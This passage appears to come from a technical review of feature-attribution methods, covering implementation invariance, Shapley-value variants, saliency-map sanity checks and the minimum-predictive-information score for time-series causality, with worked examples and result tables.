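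They also compared methods on the language model BERT, using two datasets of film reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer texts). The table gives each method's correlation with leave-one-out and its result on a removal test. The removal test measures how much better the prediction holds up when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first rather than the highest-scoring ones. Higher is better in every column. Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers.

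| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. attribute much of the gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST to the softmax step. When they bypassed that step in one layer at a time, agreement with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that one reason is that the softmax rule uses a linear approximation, which is poorly suited to estimating the large change caused by removing a whole token.

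These results count against treating implementation invariance as a sign of quality. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom but did worst on both datasets, while the two LRP variants did best on the removal test. The choice of baseline may partly explain integrated gradients' poor results, since a word has no obvious neutral value. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard for comparison. In the x₁x₂x₃ example it gives each input the full 24, and on IMDB its own removal score was less than half that of either LRP variant. Many words in a long review repeat the same opinion, so deleting any one of them may hardly change the prediction.

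## Whether the input–output function is the right thing to explain

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by appealing to what attribution means. To attribute an output is to assign credit or blame for it to the inputs, and that definition makes no reference to how the network computes the output. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. An attribution score divides credit for a model's output among its inputs.
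2. An input's share of the credit depends only on what the output would be if the inputs were different.
3. The function from inputs to outputs determines what the output would be for any input.
4. Two networks that compute the same function should therefore get the same scores.

The first step leaves open which output to explain, the second rules out any interest in how the network works inside, and the third is true by definition. The conclusion also covers only networks that agree exactly on every possible input.

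### Models that agree only on realistic data

Suppose a bank stores each customer's income twice, as x₁ and x₂, measured from the average so that zero is a natural baseline. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ make the same prediction for every customer. But for a customer with an income of 1, integrated gradients, the baseline Shapley value and occlusion all give f the scores (1, 0) and g the scores (0, 1). This does not violate implementation invariance, because the models' outputs differ when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, even though no customer has those values.

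Training does little to determine a model's output on inputs unlike its training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. A method that changes only the third input runs the model on combinations that were absent from training, and its scores depend on the resulting outputs.

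Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, measured how much a model's outputs in regions with little data can affect its attribution scores. They compared two models on two inputs with a correlation of 0.85. The first model computed x₁ everywhere, while the second computed x₁ in a region holding about 99.9% of the data and x₁ + 5x₂ outside it. Both had a test error of zero. They then scored 500 points with interventional Shapley values, which fill in the missing inputs as if someone had set the known ones by hand. x₂ never outranked x₁ in the first model, but it did for more than half of the points in the second.

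Someone could exploit this. Taufiq and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, using a classifier that relied only on race for realistic records and only on two made-up columns for unrealistic ones. Interventional Shapley values ranked a made-up column first more often than race.

No method can satisfy both the dummy axiom and completeness while giving equal scores whenever two models agree on realistic data. This equal-scores requirement is stronger than implementation invariance. In the income example, f and g would need the same scores. The dummy axiom gives x₂ zero in f and x₁ zero in g, so both inputs would have to score zero in both models. That would violate completeness, because the output rises from 0 to 1.

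The conditional Shapley value, which averages the output over data rows that match the known inputs, violates the dummy axiom. It assigns each income column a score of ½ in both models. In the experiment with correlated inputs, it ranked the unused x₂ above x₁ for more than 30% of the points, even in the model whose output equals x₁ everywhere.

Some researchers, cited by Kumar and colleagues, think a correlated input deserves credit because the credit may reveal a proxy, as when a lender uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. But Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional scores depend on which redundant columns the analyst includes. For example, let f = ab, where a and b are independent and average zero. At a = 2 and b = 3 the output is 6. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at zero, so they share the credit equally and get 3 each. Now add a column c that copies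 b. Input a completes the product in four of the six orders in which the inputs can be revealed, so it gets 4, while b and c get 1 each. If b were a protected attribute, duplicating it would cut its score from 3 to 1 without changing any prediction.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which works like the interventional version but discards combinations outside a chosen region of realistic inputs. If two models differ by at most δ in that region, each average in the Shapley formula differs by at most δ, so each score differs by at most 2δ. In the experiment with correlated inputs, x₂ outranked x₁ for 4% of points in the plain model and about 10% in the altered one. On COMPAS, race ranked first for most defendants and the made-up columns never did. However, the attack and the defence used the same estimate of the realistic region, which made the defence easier than it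 would be against a real attacker.

ManifoldShap also gives credit to unused inputs when the correlation is strong enough. If the realistic region is a narrow band around x₁ = x₂, fixing x₂ nearly fixes x₁, and the unused income column gets nearly ½ again. An earlier proposal, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, can make a worse error. Taufiq and colleagues apply it to the model exp(x₁²/2) with two independent standard normal inputs. The product depends only on x₂, so x₁, the only input the model uses, scores zero.

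The choice should depend on the question being asked. An auditor who asks whether editing one column would change a prediction needs the dummy axiom, and must accept that the model's behaviour on strange inputs affects the scores. An analyst who asks which columns carry information about the predictions for real customers can use the conditional version, but cannot conclude from a positive score that the model uses the input. Sarpong and Commey point out that the interventional and conditional versions give the same scores only when the inputs are independent, so it matters which one produced a published score.

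### Models that are nearly equal

Compressing a network or rounding its weights usually changes the outputs slightly. Implementation invariance then no longer applies, however small the change. The gap can be enormous. Take f = x₁ + x₂ and

g = f + e·sin((x₁ − x₂)/e²)

A sine lies between −1 and 1, so with e = 0.01 the outputs of f and g never differ by more than 0.01. But the added term has slopes of

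(1/e)·cos((x₁ − x₂)/e²) for x₁, and minus the same amount for x₂

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two inputs are equal, so the cosine is always 1 and the slopes are 100 and −100. Integrated gradients therefore adds 100 to the score of x₁ and subtracts 100 from the score of x₂. These changes cancel in the total, so a completeness check does not detect them. As e shrinks, the scores of the two functions differ more, even though the functions become harder to tell apart.

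The baseline Shapley value is much more stable. It uses only outputs, each of which changes by at most 0.01, so the difference between two outputs changes by at most 0.02. The score is an average of such differences, so it also changes by at most 0.02, and here it changes by only 0.003.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 101, −99 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 1 | 101, −99 |
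| Entropy-regularised integrated gradients (τ = 3) | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 1, 1 | 0.997, 1.003 |

Integrated gradients gives two models similar scores if their gradients are close as well as their outputs. If the gradients differ by at most δ along the path, the score of input i differs by at most δ times the distance that input moves. The sine example breaks this condition with a ripple that repeats every 0.0006 units. A trained network is unlikely to contain anything so extreme, but milder irregularities are common. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* cites studies in which the gradients of ordinary deep networks fluctuate sharply, and argues that averaging along a path removes only part of the noise.

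Its remedy is to stop using the gradient directly as a measure of credit. At each step along the path, the method divides the change in output among the inputs with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i and τ is a setting that evens out the weights as it grows. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the scores cannot run into the hundreds when the output moves by only 2. The paper proves that one part of the change in scores, the part due to shifting weights, has a bound that falls in proportion to 1/τ. On eleven image classifiers, it reports scores about 47 times more stable on average than those of the next-best method. These results concern small changes to the input, not to the model, but the table shows that the formula also limits the damage in the sine example. It does not prevent it, since x₂ loses all its credit.

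This stability comes with a violation of the dummy axiom. For f = x₁ with an unused second input, the gradients are 1 and 0, and with τ = 3 the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, so the unused input gets 42% of the credit. The method is also not affine scale invariant, because changing an input's unit rescales gᵢ and therefore changes the weights.

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies would also remove the ripple, but it would need many copies. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the added gradient of 100 averages to almost zero over infinitely many copies, but an average over 50 copies still has a random error of about 10.

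The baseline Shapley value has a clear advantage over integrated gradients for comparing near-identical models. But it is guaranteed to give two models similar scores only if their outputs are close on the mixtures of input and baseline it uses, and those may be the unrealistic inputs on which otherwise similar models disagree.

### Which output to explain

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities:

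pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can be any function of the input. Adding it can therefore change the gradients of the logits arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

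Suppose a lending model has a logit of x₁ for approval and 0 for rejection. Adding 5x₂ − x₁ to both makes the approval logit 5x₂ and the rejection logit 5x₂ − x₁, but it doesn't change the probability of approval, which still depends only on x₁. For an applicant at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients on the approval logit gives (1, 0) before the change and (0, 5) after it. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on the image classifier VGG19. Altering the network this way strongly distorted the heatmaps for the logits and left those for the probabilities unchanged.

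Implementation invariance is not violated, because the two approval logits are different functions. But Sundararajan and colleagues support the axiom by arguing that scores should not depend on which of two equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine a term added equally to every logit. Anyone who accepts the argument for weights should also want scores that ignore this shared term.

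Explaining a probability, its logarithm, or the difference between two logits gives such scores. In the lending example, the approval logit minus the rejection logit is x₁ both before and after the change. A logit difference is suited to explaining why the model favoured one class over another. A probability barely changes once the model is confident, so its gradient can be tiny even for inputs that would strongly affect a less confident model.

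Yet heatmaps made from logits usually look sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a logit can also act as an estimate of how typical the image is of its class. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, to bring this estimate closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and explanatory, and pushing the estimate away from the data had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear heatmap from a logit may partly show the network's estimate of what the class looks like, and not only what separates it from other classes. They recommend that tests which delete pixels measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of in a logit.

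### Function and mechanism

Two systems can compute the same function by different mechanisms, and someone studying the mechanisms will want an explanation to reflect the difference. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which two networks respond identically at a certain delay after the input, although one has four noisy units connected by feedback loops and the other is a chain without feedback. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording a single internal unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

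This difference can have practical consequences. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that linear networks with the same outputs can differ in their hidden representations and their sensitivity to noise. Of the two earlier networks that compute x₁ + x₂, one has hidden values x₁ and x₂, and the other has x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If each hidden unit receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the output noise has standard deviation 1.41s in the first network and s in the second, although their integrated gradients scores are equal.

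The natural reply is that these are separate questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies a model through pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and weights that produce the outputs. An input-attribution score is used to answer a behavioural question. The two linear networks give the same output for every input as long as nobody changes their internals. The mechanism matters once someone adds noise, removes units or trains the network further.

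This reply seems right, but it reflects a choice about what to explain that neither logic nor the meaning of "attribution" requires. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that if the axiom is dropped, the scores may carry information about matters such as architecture. A researcher interested in mechanism might count that as a benefit.

But a list of input scores conveys that information poorly. DeepLIFT's scores for the equivalent networks A and B differed, but nobody could tell from them that a threshold had moved. Scores for the hidden units, or recordings of their values, describe the mechanism directly.

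### Whether scores change when the function changes

Implementation invariance requires that models computing the same function get the same scores. A score should also change when the function changes, or it cannot explain the function. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests based on this idea. Its motivating example is an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. The resulting images look much like some published saliency maps.

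The parameter-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The data-randomisation test compares heatmaps from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained to memorise shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues applied the tests to networks that classify photographs, clothing images and handwritten digits. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and after training on shuffled labels they still highlighted most of the digit.

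"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes the aim of its weight-randomization test as sensitivity to a model's parameters, which seems to contradict implementation invariance, the requirement that models computing the same function get the same scores. The two are compatible because randomizing the weights almost always changes the function, whereas reordering the hidden units does not, so a good score can respond to the first and ignore the second. A change of function also shouldn't always alter every score. For example, at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients correctly gives (1, 1) for both x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁x₂. If scores hardly change across many images after a drastic change of weights, that is a much stronger warning than identical scores at a single input.

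For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the heatmaps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed high. The rank correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the work, traced the high correlation to two choices. About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network, and the shared zeros push the correlation towards 1. Dropping the signs discards most of the remaining difference. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated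 sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula. They did not claim that this made the method trustworthy, and they agreed that heatmaps need more careful display because people look at the picture rather than the numbers.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images in the randomisation test. A digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a faithful heatmap would then look similar before and after randomisation. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmap differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, the input was two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the task was to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation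 highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both pictures in the untrained one, so it passed the test, as did the gradient. They still hold that explanations must depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation is harder still to justify. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that unrelated random noise gets nearly the best possible result on a common measure of image similarity. They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If an input has no effect on the lower layers, it has no effect on the network's output, whatever the upper weights are. In networks with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, the outputs before and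 after randomising one layer remained clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should therefore change only partly. On three image classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than the gradient on the randomisation test but much better at finding regions whose removal lowered the output. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect.

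Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. This made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected if noise had been helping them, but the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34. Another version drops the comparison and measures how much more disordered the scores become when all the weights are random. None of the ten methods was best on every task.

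Researchers still use the test in 2026, mostly as a minimum requirement. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, treats passing the test as necessary but not as proof of scientific validity. *Playing the network backward* leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised, but one of its two remaining measures still ignores the signs of the scores.

The choice of measure can decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared heatmaps from before and after randomisation. For RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, the heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests no change, but a rank correlation of −0.08, which suggests a complete change. The paper calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all four of its measures. But the 10% of patches that integrated gradients scored highest overlapped by 0.225, more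 than twice the 0.10 expected by chance, while the overlap for RISE was at chance level.

A stricter test would check that attributions change when the weights are randomised and stay the same when the weights are rewritten without changing the function. An edge detector passes the second check but fails the first, and a method that outputs fresh noise does the reverse. A noisy gradient would still pass both, because its noise comes from the function itself.

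## Minimum predictive information: a score proved to have both invariances

Minimum predictive information measures how much each input contributes to the prediction of a target. Unlike integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, it does not start from a trained model. Wu and colleagues designed it to find out which of many time series influence which others, such as recordings of genes, neurons or share prices. They build on the economist Clive Granger's idea that series j *Granger-causes* series i if the past of j improves the prediction of i even when the pasts of all the other series are known.

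One could test this by training one network with series j and another without it, then comparing their errors. Wu and colleagues found that the errors varied too much between training runs. The approach also needs at least N² networks for N series. Wu and colleagues instead train one network per target and learn the amount of blur for each input during training.

### Learned noise on every input

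Let Xⱼ be the last K values of series j, and let y be the next value of the target series i. The network receives a blurred version of each input:

X̃ⱼ = Xⱼ + ηⱼ · εⱼ

Here εⱼ is standard normal noise and ηⱼ is its amplitude, which training adjusts along with the network's weights. Training minimises the risk

R = average of (y − f(X̃₁, …, X̃_N))² + λ · Σⱼ I(X̃ⱼ; Xⱼ)

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a charge, at a price of λ, for the information that gets through the noise. I is mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats. If an input is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the information that survives noise of amplitude η is

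I = ½ · ln(1 + s²/η²)

Noise as large as the signal lets through 0.35 nats, or half a bit. Noise a tenth as large lets through 2.31 nats.

More noise reduces the information penalty but worsens the prediction if the input is useful. The score Wⱼᵢ of series j for target i is the mutual information I(X̃ⱼ; Xⱼ) at the minimum of the total risk. To judge which scores exceed chance, Wu and colleagues add fake series, made by shuffling the examples of real ones, and look for scores above the 95th percentile of the fake series' scores.

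### The two proofs

Wu and colleagues prove that W stays the same when someone replaces an input Xⱼ with cXⱼ + d. The proof matches each choice of model and noise in the old unit with one in the new unit:

1. Multiply the noise amplitude by c. The blurred input becomes cXⱼ + d + cηⱼεⱼ, which is cX̃ⱼ + d.
2. The mutual information between cX̃ⱼ + d and cXⱼ + d equals that between X̃ⱼ and Xⱼ, because invertible changes preserve mutual information.
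3. Replace the model f with one that subtracts d, divides by c and then applies f. Its predictions are the same as before, and so is the prediction error.

The two choices have exactly the same risk, and the matching works in both directions, so the lowest-risk choice in one unit corresponds to the lowest-risk choice in the other, with the same W. For a fixed model, affine scale invariance requires an analyst to rewrite the model and convert the baseline. Here training rewrites the model, and there is no baseline to convert because an input is made absent by adding enough noise to hide its value.

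The proof of invariance to changes of weights is shorter. The prediction error depends on the weights only through the function f, and the information term doesn't depend on them at all. Two sets of weights that give the same function therefore give the same risk at every noise level. Wu and colleagues note that L1 and group L1 penalties have neither invariance.

W describes the data and the class of models available in training, not one trained network. Suppose a bank's lending model ignores income, although income helps to predict repayment. Income still gets a positive W for predicting repayment, because the method trains a new network that can use income. W therefore goes further than implementation invariance. It would stay the same even if the bank replaced its model with one that computes a different function, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether the bank's model depends on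 income.

### A worked case with one input

Let y = bx + u, where x is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and u is independent noise with standard deviation t. The best prediction from the blurred input x̃ is

b · s²/(s² + η²) · x̃

and its average squared error is t² + b²s² · η²/(s² + η²). Because W = ½ · ln(1 + s²/η²), the fraction η²/(s² + η²) equals e^(−2W). The risk is then

R = t² + b²s² · e^(−2W) + λW

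Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives 2b²s² · e^(−2W) = λ, so

W = ½ · ln(2b²s²/λ) if 2b²s² is greater than λ, and W = 0 otherwise

With b = s = 1 and λ = 0.02, W is ½ · ln(100), or 2.30 nats. The learned noise has an amplitude of about 0.1 and raises the squared error by λ/2, or 0.01. The prediction therefore gets slightly worse, although Wu and colleagues describe W as the least information an input must supply without compromising the prediction.

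| Change | b | s | W in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| Input multiplied by 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Target multiplied by 10 | 10 | 1 | 4.61 |
| Both multiplied by 10 | 1 | 10 | 4.61 |
| Target divided by 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The input's unit has no effect, as proved, but the target's unit has a large effect. Multiplying the target by 10 multiplies its squared errors by 100, while the penalty weight on information stays the same, so the method uses more information.

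Dividing the target by 10 makes the penalty on information outweigh any gain in prediction, so the model uses no information. Related methods have similar thresholds. In the doctoral thesis *Intelligence, physics and information*, Wu (2020) trained classifiers with an information penalty to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 20% of the labels wrong. The networks learned nothing until the weight on prediction, relative to the penalty, exceeded 3.25.

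The formula for W does not include the noise t in the target, so x still has a W of 2.30 when t = 10, even though it then carries almost no information about y (0.005 nats). W measures how much precision the best predictor requires in its input, not how well that input predicts the target.

### When a series is both input and target

In the time-series setting, every series is an input for some predictions and the target of others, so the target's unit matters. Suppose each value of series A is 0.9 times the previous value of series B plus independent noise, each value of B depends on A in the same way, and both series have a standard deviation of 1. With K = 1 and λ = 0.02, W is 2.20 in both directions. Recording A in a unit ten times smaller makes its numbers ten times larger. The score from A to B stays at 2.20, but the score from B to A rises to 4.50. A reader who compared the two scores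 would conclude that B drives A, even though the two series influence each other equally.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers changes to the past values used as inputs while the target stays in its old unit. But changing the unit of a whole series changes both the inputs and the target.

Standardising every series removes the problem. Wu and colleagues did this for their video-game, heart-rate and brain-signal data. In the one-input case, the score becomes

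W = ½ · ln(2r²/λ)

where r² is the share of the target's variance that x explains. The noise in the target now counts, because it lowers r². With λ = 0.002, the value Wu and colleagues used, the highest possible score is 3.45 nats, and an input that explains less than 0.1% of the variance gets zero. The price is the usual one for standardising, that the scores depend on how much each series happened to vary in the dataset.

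A different measure of prediction error would also fix this. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, use a closely related penalty, whose price they call β. They note that β is a pure ratio when the error is itself measured as information, but loses this meaning with squared error, so the user must find a suitable range for each new problem. The one-input case shows the difference. If the remaining uncertainty about y, measured by its entropy (the average of −ln p), replaces the squared error, the minimum is at

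W = ½ · ln[(1 − β)b²s² / (βt²)] when this is positive

Multiplying the target by 10 multiplies both b² and t² by 100, and the factors of 100 cancel. This version is invariant to the units of both the input and the target, so neither needs standardising.

### Which assumptions the proofs need

Wu and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough to approximate the best possible prediction, that training finds the global minimum of the risk, and that the data are unlimited. The two invariances hold under weaker assumptions.

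For affine changes, the class of models only has to contain the model that undoes the change. Any network with ordinary weights and biases in its first layer can do this, however small, by dividing the input's weights by c and adjusting the biases. A linear model without an intercept cannot undo a shift. The invariances also don't require unlimited data. With a finite sample, the old and new units match row by row, so the minimum of the sample risk has the same W in both. The stronger claim that W hardly depends on the architecture requires all three assumptions.

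Even the two invariances are guaranteed only if training reaches the global minimum, which it may not. How close it gets can depend on the inputs' units of measurement, because the initial weights and step size suit some units better than others. Wu and colleagues reduced this dependence by expressing each noise amplitude as a fraction of the series' standard deviation. But the same initial weights still give a very different starting function when the raw inputs are in the thousands than when they are small. Standardising the inputs helps here too.

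Sometimes the risk has more than one lowest point. Suppose the dataset contains two copies of the same input, with ratios of signal variance to noise variance of p and q. The quality of the prediction depends only on p + q, but the information charge depends on

½ · ln[(1 + p)(1 + q)] = ½ · ln(1 + p + q + pq)

Because of the extra pq, the penalty is smaller when all the information comes from one copy. With b = s = 1 and λ = 0.02, the scores are therefore either (2.30, 0) or (0, 2.30), and the starting weights may decide which. Wu and colleagues exclude exact copies by assuming that the inputs have a joint probability density, but near-copies still give two minima of almost equal depth. *Which bits went where?* (Murphy, Yin and Bassett, 2024) reports this effect with a similar method. In a simulated network where one process repeated another's state a step later, half of the training runs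 located the information in the first process and half in the second.

The published scores are also not exactly W. Mutual information is hard to compute for several values at once, so Wu and colleagues used an upper bound in all their experiments:

½ · Σₗ ln(1 + variance of the lth value / ηₗ²)

This bound keeps both invariances, because a change of unit multiplies the variance and the squared noise by the same factor. The bound is exact for independent normal values but too high for a series that changes slowly. For example, if three successive values are nearly equal and the noise is a tenth of their standard deviation, the values together carry about 2.85 nats, but the bound is 6.92 nats.

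### Independent inputs and indirect causes

Wu and colleagues also claim that if series j is independent of the target, its score is zero. This is false as stated, and exclusive-or is a counterexample. Let a and b be fair coin tosses coded as 0 or 1, and let y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Knowing either a or b alone leaves y at even odds, so each input is independent of the target, even though the two together determine it.

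Suppose λ = 0.02. If either input has a score of zero, the best prediction is always ½, with a squared error of 0.25. Letting both inputs through adds a penalty of at most 0.02 × 2 × 0.69, or about 0.028, and removes nearly all the error. Both scores are therefore positive at the minimum and close to 0.69 nats (one bit) each. The same happens with continuous inputs if x₁ and x₂ are independent normal variables and the target is the sign of their product plus noise.

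In their proof, Wu and colleagues show that X̃ⱼ is independent of the target, then wrongly conclude that adding X̃ⱼ to the other inputs cannot change the prediction. That conclusion requires independence *given* the other blurred inputs, which is a different condition. An input meets this condition if it is independent of the target and all other inputs taken together. The shuffled fake series are independent in this way, so the significance test is still valid, but a significant score does not show that the input and target are dependent when the other inputs are ignored.

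In this example a positive score is the better answer, since changing a changes y. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, in *Modes of Information Flow* (2018), call this pattern synergistic flow, where neither past predicts the target alone but the two together do. *Transfer entropy*, a common measure of flow between series, is zero for each input of an exclusive-or when computed one input at a time, as *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) describes. Murphy and colleagues trained their bottlenecks on such a system and found two bits in the pasts of the two sources for a single bit transferred to the target. Such scores therefore do not satisfy anything like completeness, since they measure information about the inputs and can add up to more than the information in the target.

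A separate claim is that W tends to favour direct causes over indirect ones. Wu and colleagues analyse a chain in which the first series has variance 1, the second equals the first plus noise of variance 2, and the target equals the second plus more noise. The first series scored zero at moderate λ, but they warned that it might not at very small λ. In this chain, the first series scores zero for every positive λ, because predicting the second series with a squared error of m takes at least ½ · ln(3/m) nats in total, whichever inputs supply them, and the second series alone achieves this minimum. With a tiny λ, however, the risk is almost flat and training may stop early.

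The argument relies on normal distributions. Without them, an indirect cause can score higher than a direct one. Suppose the first series clusters tightly around 0 and 10, the second adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the target follows the second. Let λ = 4. Reading only the cluster from the first series gives an information penalty of about 4 × 0.7 and a squared error of 1, for a total of about 3.8. With the second series alone, the lowest total is about 4.3, because any noise low enough to separate the clusters also lets through detail that adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error. The indirect cause therefore scores about 0.7 and the direct cause about zero. This λ is much larger, relative to the target's variance, than the one Wu and colleagues used, and they claim only a tendency. As they expected, the direct cause is the first to score above zero as λ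 falls from a high value. They also expected direct causes to stay favoured as λ falls further, but here the indirect cause comes to score higher.

### Experiments on recovering known relations

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues generated between 3 and 30 series with known links. Each possible link existed with probability ½, and link strengths spanned several orders of magnitude. They passed the past values through two nonlinear functions, then added noise. Each dataset had 9,500 examples, and they tested how well each method's scores separated real links from absent ones. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve over ten datasets, where 100 means that every real link scored above every absent one.

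| Method | 3 series | 5 series | 10 series | 20 series | 30 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum predictive information | 97.5 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 85.9 | 76.3 |
| Kernel Granger | 99.3 | 96.5 | 90.0 | 81.0 | 73.1 |
| Elastic net | 99.1 | 95.7 | 83.6 | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Linear Granger | 99.4 | 92.0 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Random scores | 60.0 | 51.6 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 44.3 |

Kernel Granger is a nonlinear version of Granger's test, and elastic net is a linear model with a penalty on its weights. The simpler methods did slightly better than minimum predictive information with three series, but did worse as the number grew. At 30 series, minimum predictive information led kernel Granger by 3.2 points, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.8 across datasets.

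These results measure how well each method recovers relations, but they don't isolate the effect of invariance. Elastic net differs from minimum predictive information both in being linear and in what it penalises, so either difference could explain its lower result. A direct test would multiply one series by 10, retrain and compare the scores.

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they varied the size of the network, with ten series. The average area was 90.0 with one hidden layer of 8 units and 94.6 with three layers of 16, and the other five networks fell between. Only the smallest network was noticeably worse. This supports the claim that the architecture matters little, but the area depends only on how the links rank, so the scores themselves may have varied more.

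In recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, heart rate strongly predicted breathing, and the score for breathing's influence on heart rate was close to zero, in line with results from earlier methods. The result held for histories from 1 to 20 steps long. On about 45,000 recorded steps of the video game Breakout, the method found most of the known influences, such as the effect of the ball's height on the reward, without false positives.

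Minimum predictive information has both invariances, but it was inaccurate when other researchers tested it on new data. *Amortized Causal Discovery* (2020) scored methods by the probability that they rank a real link above an absent one, where 0.5 is guessing. Minimum predictive information scored 0.502 on five simulated oscillators and 0.484 on simulated brain scans, while plain mutual information scored 0.616 and 0.728. On Wu and colleagues' own data with five series, minimum predictive information scored 0.973. An unsuitable λ is one possible reason for the drop, since the right value depends on the target's scale and noise.

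The method has had limited use since. The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) lists it among the neural extensions of Granger causality, but it is not among the nine methods in the benchmark *CausalTime* (2023).

### Bottlenecks in a network that is already trained

The same idea can be used to explain an existing model by keeping the model fixed and learning only the noise. Both invariances still hold as long as the analyst rewrites the model when the unit changes. For the fixed model f = bx with b = s = 1 and λ = 0.02, the score is 2.31 nats, slightly more than before because the model can't adapt to the noise. An input the model doesn't depend on gets zero, so the bank's auditor could use this version to learn something about the bank's own model.

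Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, built a method of this kind for image classifiers, called information bottleneck attribution. They add the noise in a hidden layer. Each hidden value R becomes

Z = m · R + (1 − m) · ε

where ε is normal noise with the same mean and variance as R, and the mask m lies between 0 and 1. For each image, the method adjusts the mask to keep the classification correct while passing as little information as possible. It then adds up the information at each position across the layer's channels and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. The scores are in bits per pixel, which Schulz and colleagues value as an absolute unit that allows comparisons between images and models.

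Whether this score has the two invariances depends on the hidden layer. Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies R and the noise by the same factor, and the next layer divides it out, so the number of bits stays the same. But splitting one unit into two identical copies makes the penalty count the same value twice, although the network's function has not changed, so the method is not implementation invariant. Even for a single network, the map depends on the chosen layer and on the weight given to the information penalty. In one example from Schulz and colleagues, a weight 100 times higher than one of their best settings removed all the information and left a uniform map.

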